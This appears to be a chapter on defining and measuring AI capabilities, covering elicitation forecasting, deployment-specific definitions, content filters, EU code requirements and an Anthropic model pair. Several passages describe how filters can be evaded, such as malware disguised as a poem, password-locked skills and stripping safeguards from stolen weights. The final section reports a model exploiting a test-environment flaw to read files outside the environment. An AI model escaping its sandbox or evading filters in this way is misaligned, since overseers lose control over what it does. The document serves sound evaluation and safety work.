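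$$\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples, even if the evaluator chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. At an accuracy of five percentage points, $1/\epsilon^2$ is 400, so 1,000 unrelated settings take about 400,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

The proof treats each setting as a coin that lands heads slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Tossing one coin reveals nothing about the others. If $n$ tosses are split among $m$ coins, at least one coin gets no more than $n/m$ tosses on average, and if that is far below $1/\epsilon^2$, nobody can tell whether that coin favors heads or tails. Estimating only the success rate in the worst setting doesn't help, because any setting could be the worst.

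The cost falls if the settings overlap. Suppose both the law firm and the hospital ask for summaries of long letters. The evaluator can draw questions from a common pool and reuse the results by weighting them. A question that is twice as common at the law firm as in the pool counts double in the law firm's average, and one that never comes up there counts for nothing. The number of samples is then on the order of

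$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than $\epsilon$. $V$, which Wu and colleagues call the $\chi^2$-radius, measures how badly the best possible pool fits the setting it fits worst. If the settings share no questions, $1+V$ equals $m$ and the pool saves nothing. If each setting draws evenly on half of the pool, $V$ is at most 1. With 1,000 settings and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 8,000 samples instead of 400,000, again leaving out constant factors.

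To apply the weights, the evaluator must know how common each question is in each setting. Wu and colleagues assume the evaluator knows this, which seems realistic for standard forms and multiple-choice exams. For free text, where almost every message is unique, the evaluator would have to group similar messages and estimate how common each group is.

### Failures too rare to move an average

A model can have an excellent average score and still occasionally do something terrible. If every failure counts equally, a spelling mistake lowers the average as much as recommending a fatal dose of medicine. An evaluator can give the fatal dose a million times the weight, but then the result depends mostly on how often the model recommends fatal doses, and a sample of a few thousand uses is too small to estimate that.

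Testing known groups separately can reveal failures that an average hides. Yang and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that does well on pictures from sunny days but may never have been trained on pictures of wheelchair users. A separate failure rate for those pictures would expose the problem, but only if someone thinks to measure it.

Wu and colleagues also show that tests can fail badly when every answer has to be right. A program might answer yes or no to each of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. By their argument, no evaluator with a million tests can reliably distinguish a perfect program from one that is wrong on a single unbroken block of about 275,000 inputs. The faulty program's average accuracy is 99.99997%. It can also be simple, since it only needs to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

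They expect similar results for language models but haven't proved any. The result also depends on errors being confined to a small region of inputs. With some kinds of program, any mistake in the rule makes half of the answers wrong, so a few random tests will reveal it. A language model that hasn't learned to carry when adding is closer to this case, because it will get a large share of sums wrong.

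### People who don't behave like typical users

Someone who wants to misuse a model chooses prompts for that purpose rather than drawing them at random from ordinary use. Suppose one use in ten million is a request for working malware, and the model always complies. A random sample of a million uses has a 90% chance of containing no such request. The evaluator would then correctly report that the model produces malware in less than 0.0003% of uses, even though a criminal who asked for malware would get it every time.

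Averaging only over requests for malware is an imperfect remedy, because the logs contain few of these requests and the people who send them change their prompts when one fails. A sample from last month contains at most what attackers had thought of by then. Limiting who may write prompts could make the prompts more predictable, but capability would then be defined by permitted use rather than typical use.

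### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The typical-use score also mixes capability with propensity, which is how often a model does something under given conditions. The score counts outputs where the model wasn't trying as failures, while Harding and Sharadin's definition leaves them out. A model that tries half the time and succeeds in 98% of its attempts scores 49%, the same as a model that always tries and succeeds 49% of the time. A prompt that gets the model to try every time might double the first model's score without changing the second's.

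What a model typically produces can differ widely from what some prompt can elicit. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (March 2026), Shigemura gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten kinds of situation, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of time. Half the prompts asked for a short story and half for practical advice. None of the 300 responses solved the problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without a proper cause. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 trials.

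By the rule of three, the rate of miraculous rescues with the ordinary prompts is probably below 1%. The models usually came up with one when asked, so they plainly can, but under a strict typical-use definition they would count as unable to.

Shigemura calls this suppression and suggests that it comes from training models to give responses people prefer. The study doesn't establish that. Shigemura didn't compare the models with human writers, who may also avoid ending a story with a miracle, or with models that haven't had this training. Shigemura also classified all the responses alone and counted doubtful cases as having a proper cause. The direct requests were for examples, not stories, so they show that the models can describe such solutions, and only indirectly that they could build a story around one. The difference between 0 of 300 and 75 of 90 is still much too large to be chance.

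A measure that mixes ability and motivation can be useful. Klehe and Latham had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork, and found that ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, while only ability predicted maximum performance. An employer who wants good teamwork every day cares about both. Similarly, a customer whose assistant refuses half of all reasonable requests isn't helped by the fact that it could have answered them. But a low typical-use score doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or just didn't use it, so it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about what the model could do with a different prompt.

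### The highest success rate in a whole deployment

The highest success rate expected among all the prompts in a deployment falls between the average success rate and that of the best possible prompt. With only one use, it equals the average. As the number of uses grows, it approaches the success rate of the best prompt these users would ever type.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast it from a much smaller test. They use the fact that a prompt which fails once may still succeed in one run out of a thousand. Measuring these small probabilities gives more information than recording that every prompt failed. The method has four steps:

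1. The evaluator draws a sample of prompts from the expected use, for example 1,000 of them.
2. For each prompt, the evaluator measures the probability $p$ that the model's output shows the behaviour, either from the model's token probabilities or by running the prompt many times.
3. The evaluator converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and takes the ten highest scores.
4. The evaluator fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then extends the line to rarer prompts.

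The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of distributions, the most extreme values follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces a straight line here. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the line amounts to

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

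where $C$ and $k$ are constants from the fit. In an invented example, the evaluator measures the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| One prompt in | Reaches a success probability of |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts cuts $-\log Q$ by a quarter. If the evaluator ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once, they would almost certainly not see the capability, but a user who found the best prompt in 100,000 would need only a few hundred tries with it to elicit the capability.

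The main tests used four models from 2024, which were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful answer for any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000.

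Some of the other forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. In a safety test, underestimating is worse than overestimating. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten.

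Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and checking them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. In another test, they used 100,000 system prompts that gave a model roles such as medical or sales assistant. They forecast the model's highest probability of choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 0.05.

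A deployment can also be risky when no single prompt is likely to produce a dangerous answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 99%. The researchers also forecast this overall risk by adding up the contributions from the whole range of prompts.

Their forecasts extend over at most about three orders of magnitude, for instance from 100 prompts to 90,000. They suggest that reaching the scale of deployed models, which handle billions of requests a day, takes only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual prompts in the sample can tilt it.

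The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change or when attackers tailor their prompts to the model. The method would fail completely on a model with a password-protected skill, because the users in a sample of ordinary use don't know the password, and even their ten best prompts contain no trace of it.

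## Defining capability for a stated deployment

A developer who sells access to a model usually decides how customers reach it, which tools it gets and how much each customer may use it. Under the deployment-relative definition, a model has a capability in a deployment if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions that those decisions allow. One working prompt is still enough, so the definition covers the rare attacker whom an average over ordinary use would miss. But it excludes prompts and tools that nobody can use in that deployment.

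If $B_d$ is the set of conditions that deployment $d$ allows, then model $M$ can do task $T$ in $d$ if

$$\exists\, b \in B_d : \; s(M,b,T) \ge \tau$$

This is the existential definition with a smaller set. For instance, at a 95% threshold, the model in the invented multiplication example can multiply in a deployment with a code tool but not in one without.

"Allows" must mean "makes possible" here, not "permits". A company's terms of service may forbid customers from asking for malware, but customers can still type the request, so it belongs in $B_d$. A filter that reliably deletes the request before it reaches the model removes it from $B_d$.

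### What the claim has to state

Suppose a company claims that its model can't write malware in its product. Nobody can check this until the company states:

- who writes the prompts, which may include the authors of web pages that the model reads
- which tools and data the model has
- how many tokens, hours and attempts it gets for each task
- which filters, hidden instructions and human checks stand between the model and the user
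- how long the deployment will last
- how skilled the people looking for good prompts are, and how hard they will look

A deployment's duration and the searchers' skill affect which prompts somebody will find, but not which prompts the deployment allows. A prompt that one user in a million would find probably won't matter in a two-week trial with 500 users, but somebody will almost certainly find it in a service with 100 million.

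### One model in three deployments

In this invented example, an energy company, a chatbot provider and a software firm all use the model from the multiplication example.

| | Customer-service menu | Open chat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | The company | Any customer | The firm's programmers and the authors of web pages |
| Tools | None | None | Command line and web access |
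| Budget | 500 tokens, one try | 50 messages a day | 5 million tokens, six hours |
| Safeguards | Fixed list of 20 questions | Filter on requests and answers | A programmer approves changes to shared code |
| Duration | One year | One year | Three months |
| Who searches for better prompts | Nobody | Anyone with an account | Skilled programmers |
| Best rate on three-digit multiplication | 72% | 91% | 99% |

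Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems like the first one, where users pick from a menu and software turns their choice into a hidden prompt. Here, 19 of the 20 buttons each send a fixed text. The last one, "Estimate my bill", inserts the customer's usage and price, both three-digit numbers, into a prompt that asks the model to write out its steps. If the threshold for capability is an 80% success rate, the model can't multiply three-digit numbers in this deployment. A prompt with solved examples would raise its success rate to 91%, but customers can't enter one.

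The menu also lets the company show by testing that the model can't produce malware in this deployment. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 possible pairs of numbers, so the model can receive only 810,019 different inputs. The company can run each input many times and check the outputs for malware, which would miss only outputs too rare to appear in those runs. If it later adds a box where customers describe their problem in their own words, there will be far too many possible inputs to test, and finding no malware in the tests will no longer show that the model can't produce it.

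In the open chat, the provider fixes everything except the messages. The limit of 50 messages a day gives each customer 18,250 tries a year, and a thousand customers who share their results have over 18 million.

Nobody controls all the text that the coding agent reads. A web page may contain a manual that teaches the model a new task, or instructions that somebody planted for it. The set of possible conditions changes whenever someone publishes a page, so a claim about this agent's capabilities should state the date it applies to.

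### Restricting the questions as well

A deployment also affects which queries come up. Harding and Sharadin's vase expert can't detect forgeries in general, but he would spot every forgery if he worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases the expert had seen before. A model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions likewise has the ability in a deployment where no new question arises. Narrowing the queries can therefore add abilities, while narrowing the conditions for the same queries can only remove them.

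Harding and Sharadin adjust their evaluation procedure for claims about a deployment. The evaluator draws queries in the proportions that the deployment will produce, decides how inaccurate an answer may be, and states what may vary, which for a commercial web application is usually only the prompt. The test of whether the model is trying uses only changes that could occur in the deployment. For example, if all the customers write in Dutch, the evaluator need not check whether the model gives the same answer in French.

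Anwar and colleagues suggest claiming a capability only over a stated set of inputs. A claim about a deployment also needs to state the conditions under which the model answers. For example, "adds integers of up to three digits" may be true of a model when it can write out its steps but false when it has to answer in one token.

Engineers of automated cars already make claims of this kind. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a driving system is designed to work in, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. It isn't contradictory to say that a robotaxi can drive through a city in the rain but not in snow. The comparison is weaker for misuse, because misuse involves an attacker who deliberately looks for prompts that the developer didn't plan for.

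Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources and time, instead of as one general agent. A specification for such a service would look much like a deployment claim. Such a specification suits the bill estimator well, but a general chatbot has no comparable one because its users may ask for almost anything.

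*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do given any resources and opportunities, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do with those it has now. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do after using them to get more resources and opportunities. If the software firm's agent had no calculator but could download one, exact multiplication would be a reachable capability. The distinction matters most for agents because they may acquire missing tools during a task, so a deployment claim about an agent should cover its reachable capabilities.

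### A perfect filter

Suppose a model can write malware, but its developer adds a content filter that blocks every output containing it. Harding and Sharadin say that the model and filter together can't produce malware. The model itself keeps its general ability to write malware but lacks the deployment-specific one. They call the general ability "masked", a term from the philosophy of dispositions. A standard example of masking is a glass packed in foam, which is still fragile even though it won't break if someone drops the box.

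The formula gives the same answer, because every condition in $B_d$ includes the filter, so the success rate is zero in each. The larger set $B$ also contains conditions without the filter.

A model with a filter that blocks malware would look the same to customers as a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get it to write malware. But the filter doesn't change the weights, so an engineer could get malware from the first model by switching the filter off, whereas they would have to retrain the second.

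Real filters miss some harmful outputs. If the model writes malware in 90% of attempts and the filter misses one such output in 1,000, then each attempt has a 0.09% chance of success, and 1,000 independent attempts have about a 59% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker can succeed far more often if the misses aren't random. For example, if the filter always misses malware written as a poem, an attacker who discovers this will succeed in about nine attempts out of ten.

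### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released two products that differ in almost exactly this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which Mythos relaxes for vetted users. At release, Anthropic limited Mythos to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

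Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the probe's together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, handles the blocked requests.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In one evaluation, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits, in a test environment without some of the browser's defences. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, or 98%. Anthropic reports no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1. All these evaluations consistently triggered the safeguards, so Anthropic concludes that Fable would score nearly the same as Opus 4.8.

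At a threshold of 95%, the shared model can therefore write exploits for these crashes, but someone who asks Fable 5.1 for one will normally get a weaker model's attempt. The first statement is the right one for deciding how well to guard the weights, and the second is useful for telling customers what to expect.

The second is also less certain, because it depends on the safeguards catching an attacker's requests as reliably as they caught the evaluation tasks, and attackers can choose their wording. Anthropic says it doesn't expect the safeguards to be perfectly robust.

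Fable sometimes applies a skill to one task but not to a closely related one. It will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers use that technique more often than defenders do. A list of Fable's capabilities would need separate entries for the two tasks, although both require much the same knowledge.

Anthropic says it chooses which product to test based on whether it wants to measure the underlying capabilities or what general users will experience. For some biology tests, it instead used an earlier version of the model without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Those scores are only indirect evidence about the released model.

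Even a system prompt noticeably changes a model's behavior. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, without its extra production safeguards. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on the claude.ai website with a near-final version of its system prompt. The share of harmful responses was about 11 times as high without the prompt. This is a difference in propensity, since the same weights produced both sets of answers.

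### How hard somebody has to look

The deployment-relative definition still counts prompts that nobody will ever find. One way to deal with this is to report capability as a curve showing the performance a person can expect under the best conditions they find with a given amount of effort.

In an invented deployment, everyone starts with a prompt that succeeds 40% of the time, and only one better prompt exists, which succeeds 91% of the time. Let $h$ be the chance of finding it in any given hour. After $e$ hours, the chance of having found it is $1-(1-h)^e$, so the expected success rate is

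$$C(e) = 40\% + 51\% \times \left(1-(1-h)^e\right)$$

For a beginner with $h = 0.02$ and an expert with $h = 0.2$, this gives:

| Hours of searching | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 49% | 86% |
| 100 | 84% | 91% |

With no effort, people get whatever their first prompt produces, which is probably close to typical use. As effort grows, the curve approaches the best rate the deployment allows.

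A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they want and what resources they have, and it corresponds to a point on one of these curves. A teenager with 20 hours can expect a success rate of 57%, while two experts working for a week will almost certainly reach 91%. If the threshold is 80%, the model has the capability for the experts but not for the teenager.

The 57% is an average, though, because about a third of such teenagers will have found the better prompt and the others will still be at 40%. If 3,000 of them try, about 1,000 will find it, and if one posts it online, everyone else can use it without searching. A threat model for a popular service should therefore consider all its users together, including what they tell each other.

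Nobody seems to have measured a full curve of this kind for a recent model, but Anthropic's tests give some idea of its shape. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards exploiting a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 points. Its average rose slightly, to 12.61, when the software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early, a method that requires almost no skill.

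Skill mattered more in biology. Anthropic had its own science fellows, who weren't biological weapons specialists, try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. They found they needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Across the tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. This suggests that an expert would get more from the model than a beginner in the same number of hours, but Anthropic didn't measure how either's results changed with hours of work.

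Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also depend on who is using the model. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace a world-leading specialist in a well-resourced team developing a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2. The two thresholds differ in the task as well as the user, so they aren't two levels of the same capability.

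An evaluator who wants to reassure people about a threat needs an upper bound on what the attackers could achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how high certain models will score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. A search by beginners can't provide that bound if the attackers are experts. In the table, a beginner would estimate 49% after ten hours of testing, while an expert attacker could expect 86% after the same time.

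### What the EU code and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as posing systemic risk. Developers can show how they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show compliance another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

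Appendix 3.2 of the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", for example by adapting scaffolds, tools and computing budgets or by fine-tuning. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also "match the expected use context" of the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolds or tools.

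The requirement about misuse actors determines how good the search must be, and the one about expected use determines which software to test the model with. Expected use includes products the developer is only considering, so a company thinking about selling a coding agent can't test the model only as a chatbot. It also includes known products built on similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own model. European Commission guidance on AI agents cites this paragraph among the provisions that apply to agents.

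Under the code, developers write their own risk scenarios, and these determine which misuse actors are relevant. A company whose scenarios include only amateurs will have an easier standard to meet than one whose scenarios include a government laboratory, although the code requires the scenarios to be appropriate.

It also distinguishes a model's abilities from the safeguards that mask them. Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Signatories must separately test how well their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. A model that scores high in the first evaluation can still be a safe product if its safeguards test well, but the claim of safety then depends on those safeguards.

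The code also covers effort. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and asks for enough engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to test abilities related to AI research. It called its result preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic. Because the 20 days are only an example, the shorter access doesn't show a breach, but a longer search might well have found more.

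Public information about how companies meet these requirements is incomplete. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compares Appendix 3.2 with the elicitation methods that eight developers have disclosed. These methods include using flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in tests related to weapons of mass destruction, counting a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds.

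Outside evaluators may also get more access. In a comment on a draft EU text, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a provision to give the Commission access, for its evaluations, to model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and everything the developer's employees can use. The AI Act mentions only programming interfaces and further technical means such as source code. Access to the weights would let an evaluator test what someone who stole them could do, which tests through a filtered interface can't show.

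Anthropic's compliance framework, which it uses for the EU code and a California law, divides cybersecurity capability into tiers by how much human help a model needs. In the lower tier, a model assists with known attack techniques but depends on people to complete large operations. In the upper tier, it conducts whole operations by itself and develops new techniques. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier and says it is getting closer to the upper one.

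### When the deployment changes

Defining capability for a stated deployment still works for open models, but it gives their developers very little to reassure the public with, because these models have no fixed deployment. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the filters, write any prompt, build any scaffold and fine-tune the model. A developer's claim that the model can't do something has to cover everything those people might ever do, so proving it is at least as hard as under the existential definition. A hospital that runs the downloaded model inside its own software can make a narrower claim, but only about that software.

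Scaffolds also improve after release, so a claim about a model's capabilities may become false within months. The usual remedy is to test again. Under the EU code, signatories carry out a full assessment before release and repeat it under certain conditions. They also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based for example on elapsed time, the number of users or new tools, and review their whole safety framework at least once a year.

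A safety margin covers the time between tests. If the best rate rises by at most $g$ points a month and the evaluator tests every $n$ months, the company should act when the measured rate reaches

$$\tau - g\,n$$

If the threshold is 80% and the score rises 1.5 points a month, a company that tests every six months needs to act when it measures 71%, because the score could rise 9 points before the next test. If it waited until it measured 80%, it could be up to six months late.

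A margin works for gradual improvement but not for jumps. GPT-6 Astra's best scores with two scaffolds were 37 points apart on the same day. A margin that large would mean imposing restrictions at a score of 43%, including on many models that never become dangerous.

The EU code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a signatory argues that a new model is about as safe as an older one, but it doesn't give a number. Margins also prevent ordinary users from using a model's abilities for some harmless tasks. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters because the model is more capable than its predecessor, and the company acknowledges that the filters will block some harmless requests.

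Someone could also steal the weights and run the model without its filters, so the results for Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off are a better guide to this risk than any results for Fable. Even those results could be too low, because a thief can fine-tune the model. Anthropic includes security against theft among its protections for models that it treats as having reached CB-1. This security is necessary because Anthropic's claims about Fable hold only while the weights stay on servers that run the filters.

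Testing again helps only if the developer can act on the result. If a new scaffold makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can tighten the filter, remove a tool or withdraw the model. If the weights have been stolen or published, people may learn of the danger from a new test, but the developer can't take the copies back.

Agents also acted outside their authorised settings in 2026. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a test environment and read files outside it. This is another reason to define a deployment by what it makes possible. If a test environment has a flaw, whatever the agent can reach through it belongs in $B_d$. An evaluator who doesn't know about the flaw will omit what it exposes, and a margin of a few percentage points won't make up for a whole set of missing tools.
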